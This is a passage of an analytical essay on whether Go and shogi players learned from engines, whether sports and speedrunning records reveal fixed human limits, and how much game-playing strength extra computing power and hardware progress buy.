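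Before 2017, professionals had been improving by about 0.007 points a quarter. At that pace, a gain of 0.756 points would have taken 27 years. Chinese and Korean players also gained 0.23 to 0.32 points more than Japanese players, whom Choi and colleagues believed to be less interested in engines. Their evidence for this is thin and consists mainly of how often people in each country searched for AlphaGo online and where it played its matches.

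A better comparison comes from South Korea, where men must serve 18 to 24 months in the military before they turn 29. In *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, Shin, Kim and Kim (2021) again used Leela Zero, this time to evaluate 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals between January 2014 and March 2020. They compared players doing military service, who had little or no access to engines, with everyone else. Players with access began to give up less of their chance of winning after Leela Zero became public in October 2017. The monthly figures for those in the military stayed roughly flat.

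During military service, the soldiers lost more than access to engines. They could play in at most one tournament a month and had little time to study, so they also missed the chance to learn from colleagues who were using engines. There were also few soldiers, which makes a small improvement hard to detect. Still, the comparison makes it unlikely that a change in the judging or the tournaments produced the whole gain, because either would have affected both groups.

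The quality of professional moves barely changed in the 19 months between March 2016, when AlphaGo's games became public, and the release of Leela Zero. AlphaGo's games showed people only the moves it had chosen. With Leela Zero, players could enter any position, see the winning chance of each candidate move and follow the line of play that the engine expected. Shin and colleagues concluded in 2021 that people need to see an engine's reasoning, not just its moves, to learn from it. But players could also test their own ideas on Leela Zero as often as they liked, and this extra practice may have mattered as much as seeing the engine's reasoning.

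### Better judgement or better memory?

Players may simply have memorised what the engines recommend. Shin and colleagues tested this in their 2023 paper. About 40% of the professionals' moves matched KataGo's first choice, but the remaining moves also improved after 2016. Moves 21 to 50 improved too, although by move 21 the position in 99% of games had never occurred before. Replies to an opponent who had just departed from the engine's preferred line also improved.

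The researchers also studied novel moves, defined as the first move in each game that produced a sequence not found in any earlier game in the database. Before engines, these moves lowered players' estimated chance of winning by about 0.61 percentage points more than other moves at the same stage. Afterwards the difference was 0.09 points. Novel moves improved by about 1.1 points, and other moves by about 0.6. Shin and colleagues suggest that engines encouraged players to explore, which made them better. The figures are consistent with that explanation, but they would look the same if players were using new moves that had already tested well on an engine at home.

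In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, the competitive Go player tuesdaybornwhale argues that all these tests rest on a mistaken view of how people memorise Go. Chess players learn whole positions, but Go players learn local sequences, called joseki, for the corners and sides. These areas barely affect one another early in the game, so a board can be new as a whole even when every part of it is familiar. In one of tuesdaybornwhale's practice games, the position stopped matching any in the database at move 7, yet both players were still following sequences they knew at move 36. Several moves are also often about equally good, so an opponent who avoids the engine's first choice may still be playing a move both players have studied.

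tuesdaybornwhale argues that a typical tournament game requires only five to ten real decisions before move 60, and that the important ones come later. The writer concludes that professionals have learned the openings that engines rate highly but have not improved at the later decisions.

The objection to the novelty tests is convincing, but the data don't fully support the conclusion. It relies on the 2021 finding that improvement stopped partway through the game, a point tuesdaybornwhale puts at move 60. Shin and colleagues counted each player's moves separately and found gains up to a player's 50th move, or about move 100 of the game. Games in their data averaged 216 moves. So the gains extend well past the opening, although memorised patterns may still explain many of them.

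Scoring moves by winning chance may partly explain the lack of improvement after that point. A mistake changes the winning chance more in a close game than in one that is nearly decided. If professionals now come out of the opening on more equal terms, their later errors lower that chance more than the same errors did before. They could therefore be losing less territory with each move and still show no improvement. A study could check this by measuring the later moves in points of territory.

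The same feature makes the opening gains look larger than they are. The sample of Choi and colleagues covers 15 moves by each player, so a gain of 0.756 percentage points a move adds up to about 11 percentage points. According to tuesdaybornwhale, an early mistake worth one point of territory often lowers the chance of winning by 10 to 20 percentage points. The total improvement is therefore worth roughly one point of territory or less. By comparison, half of the recent professional games that Cerioli and colleagues examined ended with a lead of more than 12 points.

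Two of the three studies used Leela Zero to rate moves, and many professionals had trained with it. Players who copied its choices would score better even where other moves were just as good. The 2023 paper's use of KataGo provides a more independent measure, although the two engines learned in similar ways and probably favor many of the same moves.

Today's professionals can't play those of 2015, so we can't test directly whether the best play has improved. Matches against engines can't replace that test yet. Lantz writes in *go lives* that in 2026 the world's top player, Shin Jin-seo, lost one game to KataGo and won two with a two-stone head start. Nobody had played such a match before, so there is no earlier result to compare it with.

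### Who learns from engines

Younger players have gained more than older ones. In Go, Choi and colleagues found that professionals under 28 improved by 0.21 to 0.27 percentage points more per move than older professionals, although the two groups had played about equally well before 2017.

Shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board as their own, shows signs of the same divide. A program first beat a professional in 2013. *AI, Ageing and Brain-Work Productivity* (Yamamura and Hayashi, 2022) compares professionals' results in three periods: before computers (1968–1989), with databases and the internet (1990–2012) and with strong engines (2013–2019). It uses the age at which a player turned professional as a sign of talent. In the engine period, talent made less difference between players of the same age, and winning chances fell faster as players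 grew older. Akira Watanabe, a winner of several major titles, said that establishing a standard sequence of moves used to take about ten years and now takes a day. Players who had spent decades learning the old sequences would have lost part of their advantage.

We can't tell from the shogi results whether the best players have improved overall, because winning rates, like ratings, only compare players with one another. Older players could be winning less because they got worse, or because they improved more slowly than their younger rivals. Telling which is true would require judging the quality of their moves, as researchers have done for chess and Go.

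It is less clear that engines teach ordinary players much. *Who Benefits from AI?* (Riedl and Bogert, 2024) followed 52,000 people for more than five years on Lichess, a free chess website where an engine will review any finished game. Players who asked for reviews improved more than those who didn't, but they were also more motivated, and the average benefit disappeared once the study controlled for motivation. Stronger players used the reviews more often and learned more from them, so the gap between strong and weak players widened.

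This doesn't contradict the results for professionals, who study for a living and can spend hours on one position. But it does weaken any argument that rests only on engines and players having improved together, because the players who use engines most might have improved anyway. The Korean comparison is less open to this objection because the law kept the soldiers away from engines.

Riedl and Bogert also found that engine reviews reduced the variety of play on the website. This can happen alongside the rise in novel moves among Go professionals, because players who follow an engine away from the old openings will soon reach positions that nobody has recorded, even if they all follow the same advice.

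## Do records in sport and speedrunning show a fixed human limit?

Sports records are a better place than chess ratings to look for a human limit because they use a fixed scale. Researchers estimate the limit by fitting a flattening curve to the series of records and finding the level it approaches. Straight lines don't work because they eventually predict times of zero or less. The lines through men's and women's 100-metre times, for example, meet at about 8.1 seconds in 2156 and keep falling, according to The Conversation's *Can the ultimate 100 m time be predicted?*.

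But a curve can keep flattening without ever levelling off. Crilly (2011), in *No limits for Usain*, imagines a 100-metre record that starts at 10 seconds and falls by 0.1 seconds in the first decade, 0.1/2 in the second, 0.1/3 in the third, and so on. The sum of these improvements grows without limit, so the record eventually passes any level. By comparison, a record with a floor of 9.76 seconds could start 0.24 seconds above the floor, with the gap shrinking by 40% every decade.

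| Decades since the start | Record with a floor (seconds) | Record without a floor (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| 1 | 9.90 | 9.90 |
| 2 | 9.85 | 9.85 |
| 3 | 9.81 | 9.82 |
| 4 | 9.79 | 9.79 |
| 10 | 9.76 | 9.71 |
| 100 | 9.76 | 9.48 |

The curves never differ by more than 0.005 seconds in the first four decades, so forty years of results would fit both equally well. Crilly's imaginary record has no floor, yet it would take about 124,000 years to fall below 9 seconds. A real floor must exist, because nobody can run 100 metres in zero seconds, but it is doubtful whether past records can show where it is.

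### A limit for every Olympic event

Berthelot, Thibault and colleagues (2008), in *The Citius End*, tried to find the limits from 3,263 world records set between 1896 and 2007. The records came from 147 Olympic events in athletics, swimming, cycling, speed skating and weightlifting. For each event they fitted a curve of the form

R(t) = b + D·e^(−a·t)

Here R is the record and b is its limit. Time t runs from 0 at the first record in a period to 1 at the last, D is the difference between those two records, and a sets how sharply the curve bends. On average, a was 3. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, such a curve closes 95% of its distance to the limit within the period. A single curve rarely fitted a whole century, so the researchers began a new one wherever the fit got worse. Most events needed two or three curves, each covering about nine records.

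By this method, records stood at 75% of their limits in 1896 and 99% in 2007. Berthelot and colleagues then estimated when 125 of the records would come within 0.05% of their limits, about four seconds in a marathon. They expected half to do so by 2027 and 90% by 2068, though the interval around the 2027 date ran from 2002 to 2120. CORDIS's *Sporting world records to end in 2060* reports a bolder public forecast from the team, that nobody would set a new record after 2060.

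The slowdown itself is well supported by evidence that doesn't depend on the curves. After 1971, new records per event fell from 0.72 to 0.17 a year. The average improvement shrank from 2.4% in the first 30 years to 1.0% in the last ten.

The evidence for the limits is much weaker. The formula contains a limit, b, so fitting it always produces one, even for a record like Crilly's that has none. The curves' close fit isn't surprising, since each had about nine records and the breaks were placed wherever they improved the fit.

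### The forecasts and the records since

In February 2008, Afrik-News (2008) reported that the team put the limit for the men's 100 metres at 9.67 seconds, when the record was 9.74. Eighteen months later, Usain Bolt ran 9.58. His time was within the average margin of error for the fitted limits, which was 2.28% either way, or about 0.22 seconds for the 100 metres. But if a limit is uncertain by more than 2%, we can't tell whether the record is within 1% of it.

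Other estimates of the fastest possible men's time differ widely too. The econometricians John Einmahl and Jan Magnus put it at 9.29 seconds, according to Tilburg University. The biologist Mark Denny estimated 9.48, according to *100-meter sprint world record could go as low as 9.48 seconds* (2008). *Accurate Estimates of Ultimate 100-Meter Records* (Einmahl and He, 2025) used several fast times from each of thousands of athletes and put the limit at 9.56, just below Bolt's record. That record has lasted 17 years, so this estimate may be right.

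The forecast for 2027 can't be checked yet, because it concerns how much records will improve after that date, but a claim from a later study can. In *Athlete Atypicity on the Edge of Human Achievement* (2010), Berthelot, Tafflet and colleagues fitted curves to the yearly top ten in 36 athletics events and judged that 64% of the events had stopped improving, on average around 1993. They dated the earliest halt, in the women's 1500 metres, to about 1981. The record then was 3:52.47, and it has since fallen to 3:48.68, which Faith Kipyegon ran in 2025. This doesn't refute the finding about the group, because one exceptional runner can break a record while the rest of the top ten doesn't improve, but it does show that a plateau in the group doesn't mean the record will stand.

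Many other records have barely improved. The men's long jump record was set in 1991 and the high jump record in 1993, and the women's records from 100 to 800 metres all date from the 1980s. But long-standing records can still be broken. In July 2026 Josh Kerr ran the mile in 3:42.66, the first improvement in 27 years according to CBS News' *Men's mile record broken for first time since 1999* (2026).

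The marathon shows how an estimated limit can move. In April 2026 Sabastian Sawe won the London Marathon in 1:59:30, and World Athletics' *Ratified* (2026) confirms it as the first official marathon under two hours. In 2019 the economist Simon Angus forecast this for May 2032 and estimated the fastest possible time at 1:58:05, according to Monash University's *Stopwatch set for milestone marathon in 2032*. Outside notes that the physiologist Michael Joyner reached almost the same limit, 1:57:58, in 1991 using measurements of the body instead.

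Angus has rerun the calculation as new records came in. Monash Lens' *Kenya's Sawe breaks the two-hour barrier* puts the estimated limit at 1:55:40 in 2023 and 1:54:00 in 2026. The record in the 2019 data was 3 minutes 34 seconds slower than the limit estimated then. Sawe's record is 5 minutes 30 seconds slower than the 2026 limit, so runners are now further from the estimated limit even though they have got faster. The estimate fell partly because Angus changed an assumption in 2023 and began to model a runner as exceptional as Kelvin Kiptum, the previous record holder.

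Forecasts based on physiology have had mixed results. In 1989 François Péronnet and Guy Thibault projected trends in runners' strength and aerobic power. Mureika's *How Good Can We Get?* lists the times they expected by 2028.

| Men's event | 1989 forecast for 2028 | Record in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 metres | 9.57 | 9.58 |
| 800 metres | 1:36.18 | 1:40.91 |
| 1500 metres | 3:17.45 | 3:26.00 |
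| Mile | 3:33.29 | 3:42.66 |
| 10,000 metres | 25:32.27 | 26:11.00 |
| Marathon | 1:59:36 | 1:59:30 |

The forecasts for the shortest and longest races were very close, but the same method was much too optimistic about the distances in between. The 100 metres forecast was also partly lucky, because it started from Ben Johnson's time of 9.83 seconds, which officials later struck from the records.

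### Shoes, drugs, talent and rules

A curve fitted to records can at best estimate a limit for the conditions in which athletes set them. Swimming is the clearest example. Berthelot and colleagues (2010) found that 47% of swimming events had stopped improving by about 1990. The sport's governing body allowed full-body suits in 1999, and every event began to improve again. Berthelot, Sedeaud and colleagues (2015), in *Has Athletic Performance Reached its Peak?*, estimate that three generations of suits improved performances by about 3% before a ban in 2010. The apparent bodily limit in those events was partly due to the drag of water on skin and ordinary trunks.

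Running shoes may have had a similar effect. *Influence of advanced footwear technology on sub-2 hour marathon* (2021) finds significant evidence that the shoes Nike introduced in 2017, and others like them, improved top performances in long-distance races. In the model of *A minimal power model for human running performance*, using about 1% less energy to run at the same speed would have been enough to bring the 2018 marathon record below two hours. Delayed Gratification's *A matter of time* (2026) reports that after Sawe's race, some people on running forums credited the shoes and advances in nutrition. The records alone can't show how much each contributed.

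Doping can create a false plateau in records. If athletes set records with drugs and testing then improves, clean athletes may take decades to match them, even while improving. Berthelot and colleagues counted eleven outstanding athletics records from 1988, the year before officials approved surprise tests outside competitions. Seven of them, all in women's events, still stood in 2010.

Records also depend on the number of competitors. The 1896 Olympics had 240 athletes from 14 nations, while the 2004 Games had about 11,100 from 202. A larger pool is more likely to contain someone exceptional. So even if what the human body can do stays the same, records should fall faster while a sport is spreading and more slowly once it has reached most of the world.

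A sport's rules can affect its records more than any of this. Jens Voigt set an official one-hour cycling record in September 2014 by riding 51.1 kilometres. The record for streamlined recumbent bicycles, which the official rules exclude, was 91.6 kilometres.

### Speedrunning

Speedrunners try to finish a video game as fast as possible, under rules that the players agree on. A game may have several categories with different rules, each with its own record. The body matters less than in athletics, and players can improve by finding better routes as well as by playing more precisely. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, studied 1,731 records in 25 categories, taken from the 100 most popular games on the website speedrun.com. They found that improvements shrink according to a power law:

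ln(R_t / R_(t+1)) = A·t^β

R_t is the t-th record, A sets the size of the first improvement, and β sets how quickly later improvements shrink. With the average values of A and β for the first 50 records, the first improvement is about 8%, the tenth about 1% and the fiftieth about 0.2%.

To make forecasts, Erdil and Sevilla used a random-effects model, in which each category has its own A and β, drawn from a distribution that all the categories share. This pulls unusual estimates towards the average, which helps when a category has only a few records.

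The researchers fitted the model to the first ten records in each category and forecast the size of the 1,481 improvements that followed. The model's average error was 0.59 percentage points, against 0.77 for a baseline that always predicts no improvement. On a measure that gives large errors more weight, the model improved on the baseline much less, with an error of 3.20% against 3.33%, because no method could predict the occasional big jumps. The model's lead over a moving average of recent improvements was small enough to be due to chance.

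This baseline is easy to beat, because the test includes only cases in which somebody set a new record. A harder test is to predict what the record will be in eight weeks, when it may not have changed. Erdil and Sevilla made this prediction by fitting a separate power law to each category and simulating the gaps between records. The error fell from 3.99% to 3.17%, so past records help to predict the near future.

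The exponent β also determines whether the fitted curve has a floor. If β is −1, the improvements shrink like 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, as in Crilly's example, and their sum has no limit. If β is below −1, they shrink fast enough for the sum to stay finite, and the record approaches a floor above zero. For the first 50 records, the average β was −0.93, with a 95% interval from −1.01 to −0.86. This average is too close to −1 to say whether the typical category has a floor.

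Anyone who analysed only the first ten records would have inferred a floor with more confidence, because the average β was −1.30 and the whole interval lay below −1. The next forty records made that floor doubtful. The choice of data may also exaggerate how long progress lasts, since the study included only categories with at least 50 records and so left out any that had stalled early.

Erdil and Sevilla applied a similar model to machine-learning benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems. Their data ended in November 2021 and contained 1,552 improvements on the best previous result, across 435 benchmarks. They converted error rates to log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), so that a cut from 2% to 1% counts as a much larger improvement than one from 50% to 49%. They then predicted the last improvement on each of 254 benchmarks using only the earlier ones. The prediction error was 16.9%,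 compared with 24.0% for the no-improvement baseline.

Here β was about −0.57, so gains were shrinking much more slowly than in speedrunning, with no sign of a floor. But no benchmark had more than 13 improvements, and a model in which gains shrink exponentially did almost as well. The data therefore show that progress on a typical benchmark was slowing, but they don't establish what kind of curve it was following.

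### Slowing, stopping and board games

Records can become rarer even when performance isn't approaching a limit, because a record is the best of many attempts. If a record is as good as the top 10% of attempts, beating it takes about ten more attempts. The new record will on average be around the top 5%, so beating that takes about twenty. Erdil and Sevilla show that if people kept trying at the same rate and never improved, the waits would eventually grow by a factor of about 2.7 with each record. In speedrunning, the waits stay roughly constant or grow slowly, so players must be improving or making more attempts.

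Sports records support the claim that the best athletes improve more slowly than they used to. They rarely show that improvement has ended, because that claim is a prediction about every future attempt. The estimated limits also depend heavily on the curve fitted to the data and on the latest record.

A sprinter's limit depends on muscles, tendons and energy supply. A chess player's depends on memory, judgement and how much the player can calculate before the clock runs out. Human chess skill must also have a limit, because brains are finite, but 100-metre times don't show where that limit is or how close players are to it.

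Speedrunning is more like chess and Go than sport is, because much of its progress comes from discoveries that other players can copy, as they copy openings. A new source of discoveries can restart progress that seemed to have ended. The quality of professional Go openings barely changed from 1950 to 2015, and a curve fitted to those years would have put the limit at about the level players had already reached. Players passed that limit within a few years of getting strong engines to study with.

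## How much playing strength does extra computing power buy?

The argument for obsolescence also includes the claim that machines keep improving because their hardware keeps getting faster. Faster hardware does make programs stronger, but programmers have had to multiply the computing power for each equal gain in rating points.

### From positions to rating points

The price is steep because each extra turn of search multiplies the work. With 10 possible moves a turn, a machine 1,000 times as fast sees only three turns further. In general, a machine that can evaluate N positions in a game with w moves a turn can search to a depth of

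d = log(N) / log(w)

*Research Re* (2024), an older thesis on search put online that year, gives an example from chess. A program that evaluates a million positions a second and has two hours for 40 moves can spend three minutes on each move, enough for 180 million positions. With 35 possible moves a turn, there are about 53 million positions five turns ahead and 1.8 billion six turns ahead. The program can complete a five-turn search but only about a tenth of a six-turn one, and a machine ten times as fast would still fall just short of six. Pruning reduces the factor by which each extra turn multiplies the positions to search, but depth still grows only with the logarithm of the number of positions searched.

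How much strength each extra turn adds is a separate question, which arithmetic can't answer. If every turn added the same number of rating points, then strength would follow a straight line:

Elo = a + b · log₁₀(C)

Here C is computing power and b is the number of points gained from each tenfold increase. But each extra turn a program looks ahead could add less strength than the last, because a program that already looks far ahead has fewer mistakes left to correct.

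### Chess and Go programs since 1957

Thompson and colleagues fitted this line to chess programs from 1957 to 2019, measuring computing power by the number of positions a program evaluated per second. They found that b was 242 and a was 1,078, and that computing power explained 88% of the variation in ratings. For Deep Blue, which examined 200 million positions a second, the line gives a rating of about 3,087, some 280 points higher than Sonas gave it for the 1997 match. Ratings typically differed from the line by about 180 points, so the line describes progress over decades better than the strength of any one machine.

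The computing power of chess programs grew by an average of 38% a year, a factor of about 10^0.14. The line rises by 242 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, so this growth corresponds to 0.14 × 242, or about 34 points a year. The programs gained 37.6 points a year, so the growth in computing power could account for about 90% of their progress.

That share is probably too high. Software improved over the same years, and a fitted line can't separate the effect of computing power from that of anything else that rose alongside it. Thompson and colleagues therefore ran a second test, which compared changes in rating with changes in computing power. In chess, the estimate fell to 93 points per tenfold increase, with a 95% interval from about −15 to 201, and computing power explained only 3% of the variation. At 93 points, computing power would account for 13 of the 37.6 points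 a year. The researchers point out that this test is stricter because it counts only immediate effects, and programmers may need time to make full use of a faster machine. The ratings also combine results from games against people before 2006 with later results from a championship in which programs play each other.

For Go, Thompson and colleagues found a gain of 246 points per tenfold increase in computing power. The computing power of Go programs had roughly doubled every year since 1990, which corresponds to a gain of about 71 points a year on the fitted line. But computing power explained only 49% of the variation in playing strength, and a typical program was almost 400 points off the line. The stricter test supports the Go result better than the chess result, with an estimated gain for Go of 209 points per tenfold increase.

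The close match between 242 and 246 is probably a coincidence, because the chess figure is based on positions per second and the Go figure on arithmetic operations per second. The Go ratings were also converted from ranks and handicaps, so a point may not mean quite the same thing in the two games.

Thompson and colleagues found the same pattern, in which a steady gain requires multiplied computing power, in three fields outside games. Each tenfold increase went with:

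- a reduction of a third of a degree Fahrenheit in the error of three-day temperature forecasts in the United States
- a gain of 6.7 points, on a scale of 0 to 100, in predicting the shapes of proteins
- a rise of 43 percentage points in the share of BP's exploratory offshore wells that found oil, after an adjustment for the easiest sites running out

The weather result has a clear mechanism, since forecasting models divide the atmosphere into boxes, and halving the boxes' size in all three dimensions makes eight times as many. The other two results are weaker because the protein estimate is based on five programs and the oil estimate on BP alone, the only one of four oil companies whose data the researchers considered good enough.

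### Programs that learn from self-play

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much extra training and extra search improve a program's play in Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 neural networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 using the AlphaZero method, in which a network plays against itself with the help of search and then learns to predict what the search found. Jones rated the networks using about 700 million games between their saved versions.

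Beyond a minimum amount of training, each tenfold increase added about 500 Elo points, until the programs reached perfect play. The training needed for perfect play rose about sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and column. These relationships were regular enough for results on small boards to predict results on larger ones.

Jones summarised the gain as a rule: a program with twice as much training as its opponent wins about two-thirds of the time. (A slope of exactly 500 gives 70%.) The same odds arise if each player draws random numbers in proportion to its computing power and the highest number wins, because a player with twice its opponent's computing power draws two of every three numbers. Perhaps playing Hex well amounts to sampling many strategies and using the best, but Jones accepts that the similarity may be a coincidence.

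Training can also replace search. On the 9×9 board, a program with ten times as much training needed only about a fifteenth as much search to play equally well. This substitution reaches its limit when the program searches only one position before each move. Training takes a lot of computing power because it has to improve play in every position that might arise, while search only has to improve the next move. But a developer trains the program once, and the program searches at every move of every game, so extra training makes more sense for a program that will play many games.

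Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, explained what a straight line in Elo means. Suppose each player has a strength γ, and A's expected score against B is γ_A / (γ_A + γ_B). A player three times as strong as the opponent then scores 75%. Elo puts this strength on a logarithmic scale, with a rating of 400 · log₁₀(γ). If the rating rises by b points with each tenfold increase in computing power, then strength follows a power law:

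γ ∝ C^(b/400)

Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero-style programs on Connect Four and Pentago, where players try to get four and five pieces in a row, respectively. They rated about 2,000 trained programs and found that in both games, strength grew in proportion to training compute raised to the power 0.55. Ten times as much compute therefore adds 220 Elo points. This makes a program about 3.5 times as strong, so it should score 78% against the weaker version.

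Whether the returns diminish depends on the measure. Each tenfold increase in computing power multiplies strength by the same factor, but each extra rating point requires more computing power than the last. Against a fixed opponent, the gain in score also shrinks, because no player can score more than 100%. Another 242 points would raise Stockfish's expected score against Carlsen at his peak only from about 98% to 99.5%. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) note in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that any budget smartphone can now beat a world champion. More computing power still helps one engine beat another, but it makes almost no difference against a human.

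In later work, the straight line sometimes fails well before perfect play. Neumann and Gros (2024) found in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* that larger networks for checkers and the African game Oware improved up to a certain size and then got worse. Oware networks trained with different settings did better, so the programs hadn't reached a ceiling. In both games, many lines of play lead to the same few endings, so these positions appear unusually often in training. The largest networks evaluated these endings more accurately but the more important early positions less accurately.

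Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, used two single-player video games, Starpilot and Craftax, to test whether small training runs can predict large ones. To calculate Elo ratings, they had pairs of programs play the same 1,024 levels and counted the higher score on each level as a win. These ratings were much easier to predict than the programs' average scores. The fitted lines rose by 241 Elo points per tenfold increase in training for Starpilot and 224 for Craftax.

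| Game | Where the computing power went | Elo per tenfold increase | Expected score with twice the computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, 1957–2019 | Choosing moves | 242 | 60% |
| Go, from 1990 | Choosing moves | 246 | 60% |
| Hex | Training | about 500 | 70% |
| Connect Four and Pentago | Training | 220 | 59% |
| Starpilot | Training | 241 | 60% |
| Craftax | Training | 224 | 60% |

Most of these figures are between 220 and 250, but Hex is an exception. Neumann and Gros couldn't explain the difference, though they suggest that the type of game or the design of the networks may be responsible.

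The lines that Zheng and colleagues fitted became less accurate the further they extended them. At ten times the training used for the fit, the predictions were about 40 points too high for Starpilot and 45 too low for Craftax. At a hundred times, both were about 80 points too high. In Craftax, the last tenfold increase in training added only about 100 points. Part of the shortfall may have come from network size, since the researchers tried only one size in the largest runs. During one stretch of Craftax training, a smaller network overtook a larger one because the programs were giving up fighting in favor of a more rewarding skill, entering a dungeon. The researchers doubt that one law holds for every game.

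### Smaller gains at high speeds

Chess programs have improved through both better hardware and better software. Changing only the thinking time of a single program separates the two effects. Hippke (2021), in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, had Stockfish 8 play a copy of itself with half as much time, then halved the time again, and so on, for twelve halvings in all. The table combines the results in steps of four doublings, with each step a sixteenfold increase in positions examined per move.

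| Positions examined per move | Rating | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4,300 to 68,300 | 1903 to 2802 | 899 |
| 68,300 to 1.1 million | 2802 to 3205 | 403 |
| 1.1 million to 17.5 million | 3205 to 3302 | 97 |

At 242 points per tenfold increase, each of these steps would have added 291 points. Stockfish gained three times that at the slow end and a third of that at the fast end. The last doubling added only 14 points in a 100-game match, which is too few games to distinguish 14 points from zero. But the decline in gain per doubling over all twelve doublings is far too large to be due to chance.

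The point at which the gains shrink depends on the engine. Hippke reports that the engine Houdini 3, in a similar experiment, gained more than 70 points per doubling up to about 4 million positions a move, while Stockfish 8's gains fell below that level at about 1 million.

Programs that learn from self-play also gain less from extra search the more they already search. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a small chess network for two and a half days on a single machine with eight consumer graphics cards. The network was rated 1,658 without search, 2,456 with 100 searches a move, 2,925 with 1,000, 3,114 with 10,000 and 3,251 with 100,000. The three tenfold increases added 469, 189 and 137 points. Part of this decline may have occurred because the program ran several searches at once at the two highest settings to save time, which can make each search less useful.

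The jump of about 800 points between no search and 100 searches shows how much even a trained network depends on looking ahead. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) describes a similar gap in DeepMind's game programs and reports that they improved more with extra thinking time than conventional engines did.

Even if the gains from search shrink this much, a straight line still fits six decades of chess well, probably because few programs stayed the same for long. As one program's gains began to shrink, programmers replaced it with a better one that used the same hardware better. The historical figure of 242 points therefore includes improvements in both hardware and software, and it would probably overestimate what today's engines could gain from hardware alone.

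The gains from extra computing power shrank too late to keep people ahead. Stockfish 8 was still improving quickly when its rating was close to that of the best human players, and the first doubling of computing power after it reached 2802 added 175 points. The gains became small only above about 3,200. Computer ratings aren't strictly comparable with human ones, but a gap of several hundred points is large enough to allow for considerable error in the comparison.

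### If computing power stops getting cheaper

For decades, buyers got more computing power without paying much more, largely because the number of transistors per chip doubled regularly, as Intel co-founder Gordon Moore had predicted (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by Intel co-founder Gordon Moore*). Transistors are the tiny switches that carry out a chip's operations, and fitting more of them on a chip made each operation cheaper. This pattern, known as Moore's law, describes what manufacturers achieved, so nothing guarantees that it will continue.

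Thompson and colleagues warn that if computing power stops getting cheaper, the cost of progress will rise as fast as the computing power it needs. At 242 points per tenfold increase in computing power, a developer with a $10,000 machine would need to spend $100,000 to gain 242 points and $1 million to gain 484. Progress would probably slow long before reaching a physical limit, because few people would pay for it. Willingness to pay can disappear quickly. In chess, the cost of the leading systems peaked when Deep Blue played Kasparov in 1996 and 1997, and has fallen since.

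Suppose a machine is 300 points behind a human champion who gains 5 points a year. Its developer has a fixed budget, its software doesn't improve, and each tenfold increase in computing power adds 242 points. The forecast date for the machine to overtake the champion then depends on how quickly computing power gets cheaper.

| Time for computing power per dollar to double | Machine's gain per year | Years to crossover |
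|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 73 | about 4 |
| 2 years | 36 | about 10 |
| 4 years | 18 | about 23 |
| 10 years | 7 | about 131 |
| 15 years or more | less than 5 | never |

If computing power doubles every four years instead of every two, the machine takes more than twice as long to catch the champion, because it gains less each year while the champion improves at the same pace. If doubling takes ten years, the forecast is almost meaningless, since a small change in the champion's progress could move the date by decades or keep the machine from ever catching up.

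Moore's law is slowing. *What's next for computing?* (Koomey, 2026) reports that the number of transistors on ordinary processors has fallen behind the old trend, according to data up to 2025. The research centre imec still expects manufacturers to keep shrinking their circuits for another twelve years, according to *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* (Shilov, 2026). The smaller circuits may, however, arrive late or be expensive.

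Computing power can also keep rising after growth in transistor counts slows, if designers use the transistors better. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers the chips that dominate AI training. From 2007 to 2025, the chips' speed doubled every 1.43 years for 16-bit arithmetic, which is less precise but good enough for many neural networks, and every 1.67 years for 32-bit arithmetic. Launch prices rose by 14.8% a year, so speed per dollar grew more slowly than speed. For 16-bit arithmetic, it grew by 40.8% a year, doubling about every two years.

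On these figures, the two-year row of the table would still apply to a developer with a fixed budget. But much of the increase came from adding circuits specialised for neural networks, and designers can't repeat that step indefinitely. Del Sozzo and colleagues also found that the speed per dollar at which data moves between chip and memory improved by only 7.8% a year. A program limited by that speed would be closer to the ten-year row. Engines such as Stockfish 8, which run on ordinary processors, benefit little from faster AI chips.

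Fogelson and colleagues consider how slower growth in computing power would affect developers with different budgets. A developer who can afford to keep adding computing power may keep an Elo lead over one who can't. But both developers' programs would eventually win almost every game against the same human champion, and the slowdown would mainly delay this for the developer with less money.

Slower hardware progress could therefore delay or even prevent machines from overtaking people in games where they haven't yet done so, but it wouldn't help people catch up in chess, because existing engines would stay as strong as they are. If the top engine rating stayed at 3547 and the top human rating rose by 5 points a year from Carlsen's peak, people would need 133 years to draw level.

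## How much of the machines' progress came from hardware?

Thompson and colleagues fitted a line to six decades of chess programs and found that computing power explains 88% of the variation in ratings. That figure measures how closely ratings and computing power rose together, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from hardware.

### Two trends that rise together

Suppose a tenfold increase in computing power adds 120 rating points, and better software adds another 17 points every year. At the historical growth in computing power, a factor of about 10^0.14 a year, hardware also adds about 17 points a year (0.14 × 120). Programs then gain 34 points a year in all. A researcher who plots ratings against computing power will find a slope of 34/0.14, or about 240 points per tenfold increase, which is twice the true effect of hardware. In general,

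fitted slope = b + s/g

Here b is the true gain from a tenfold increase in computing power, s is the yearly gain from software, and g is the number of tenfold increases per year. The line would also fit almost perfectly, because computing power and software both follow steady trends. Software progress would count towards the unexplained 12% only where it departed from its own trend.

Thompson and colleagues partly allow for this in their conclusion, where they credit computing power "and implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it". They also point out that engineers have shown by experiment that extra computing power improves results. Those experiments don't measure how much of the historical gain came from hardware.

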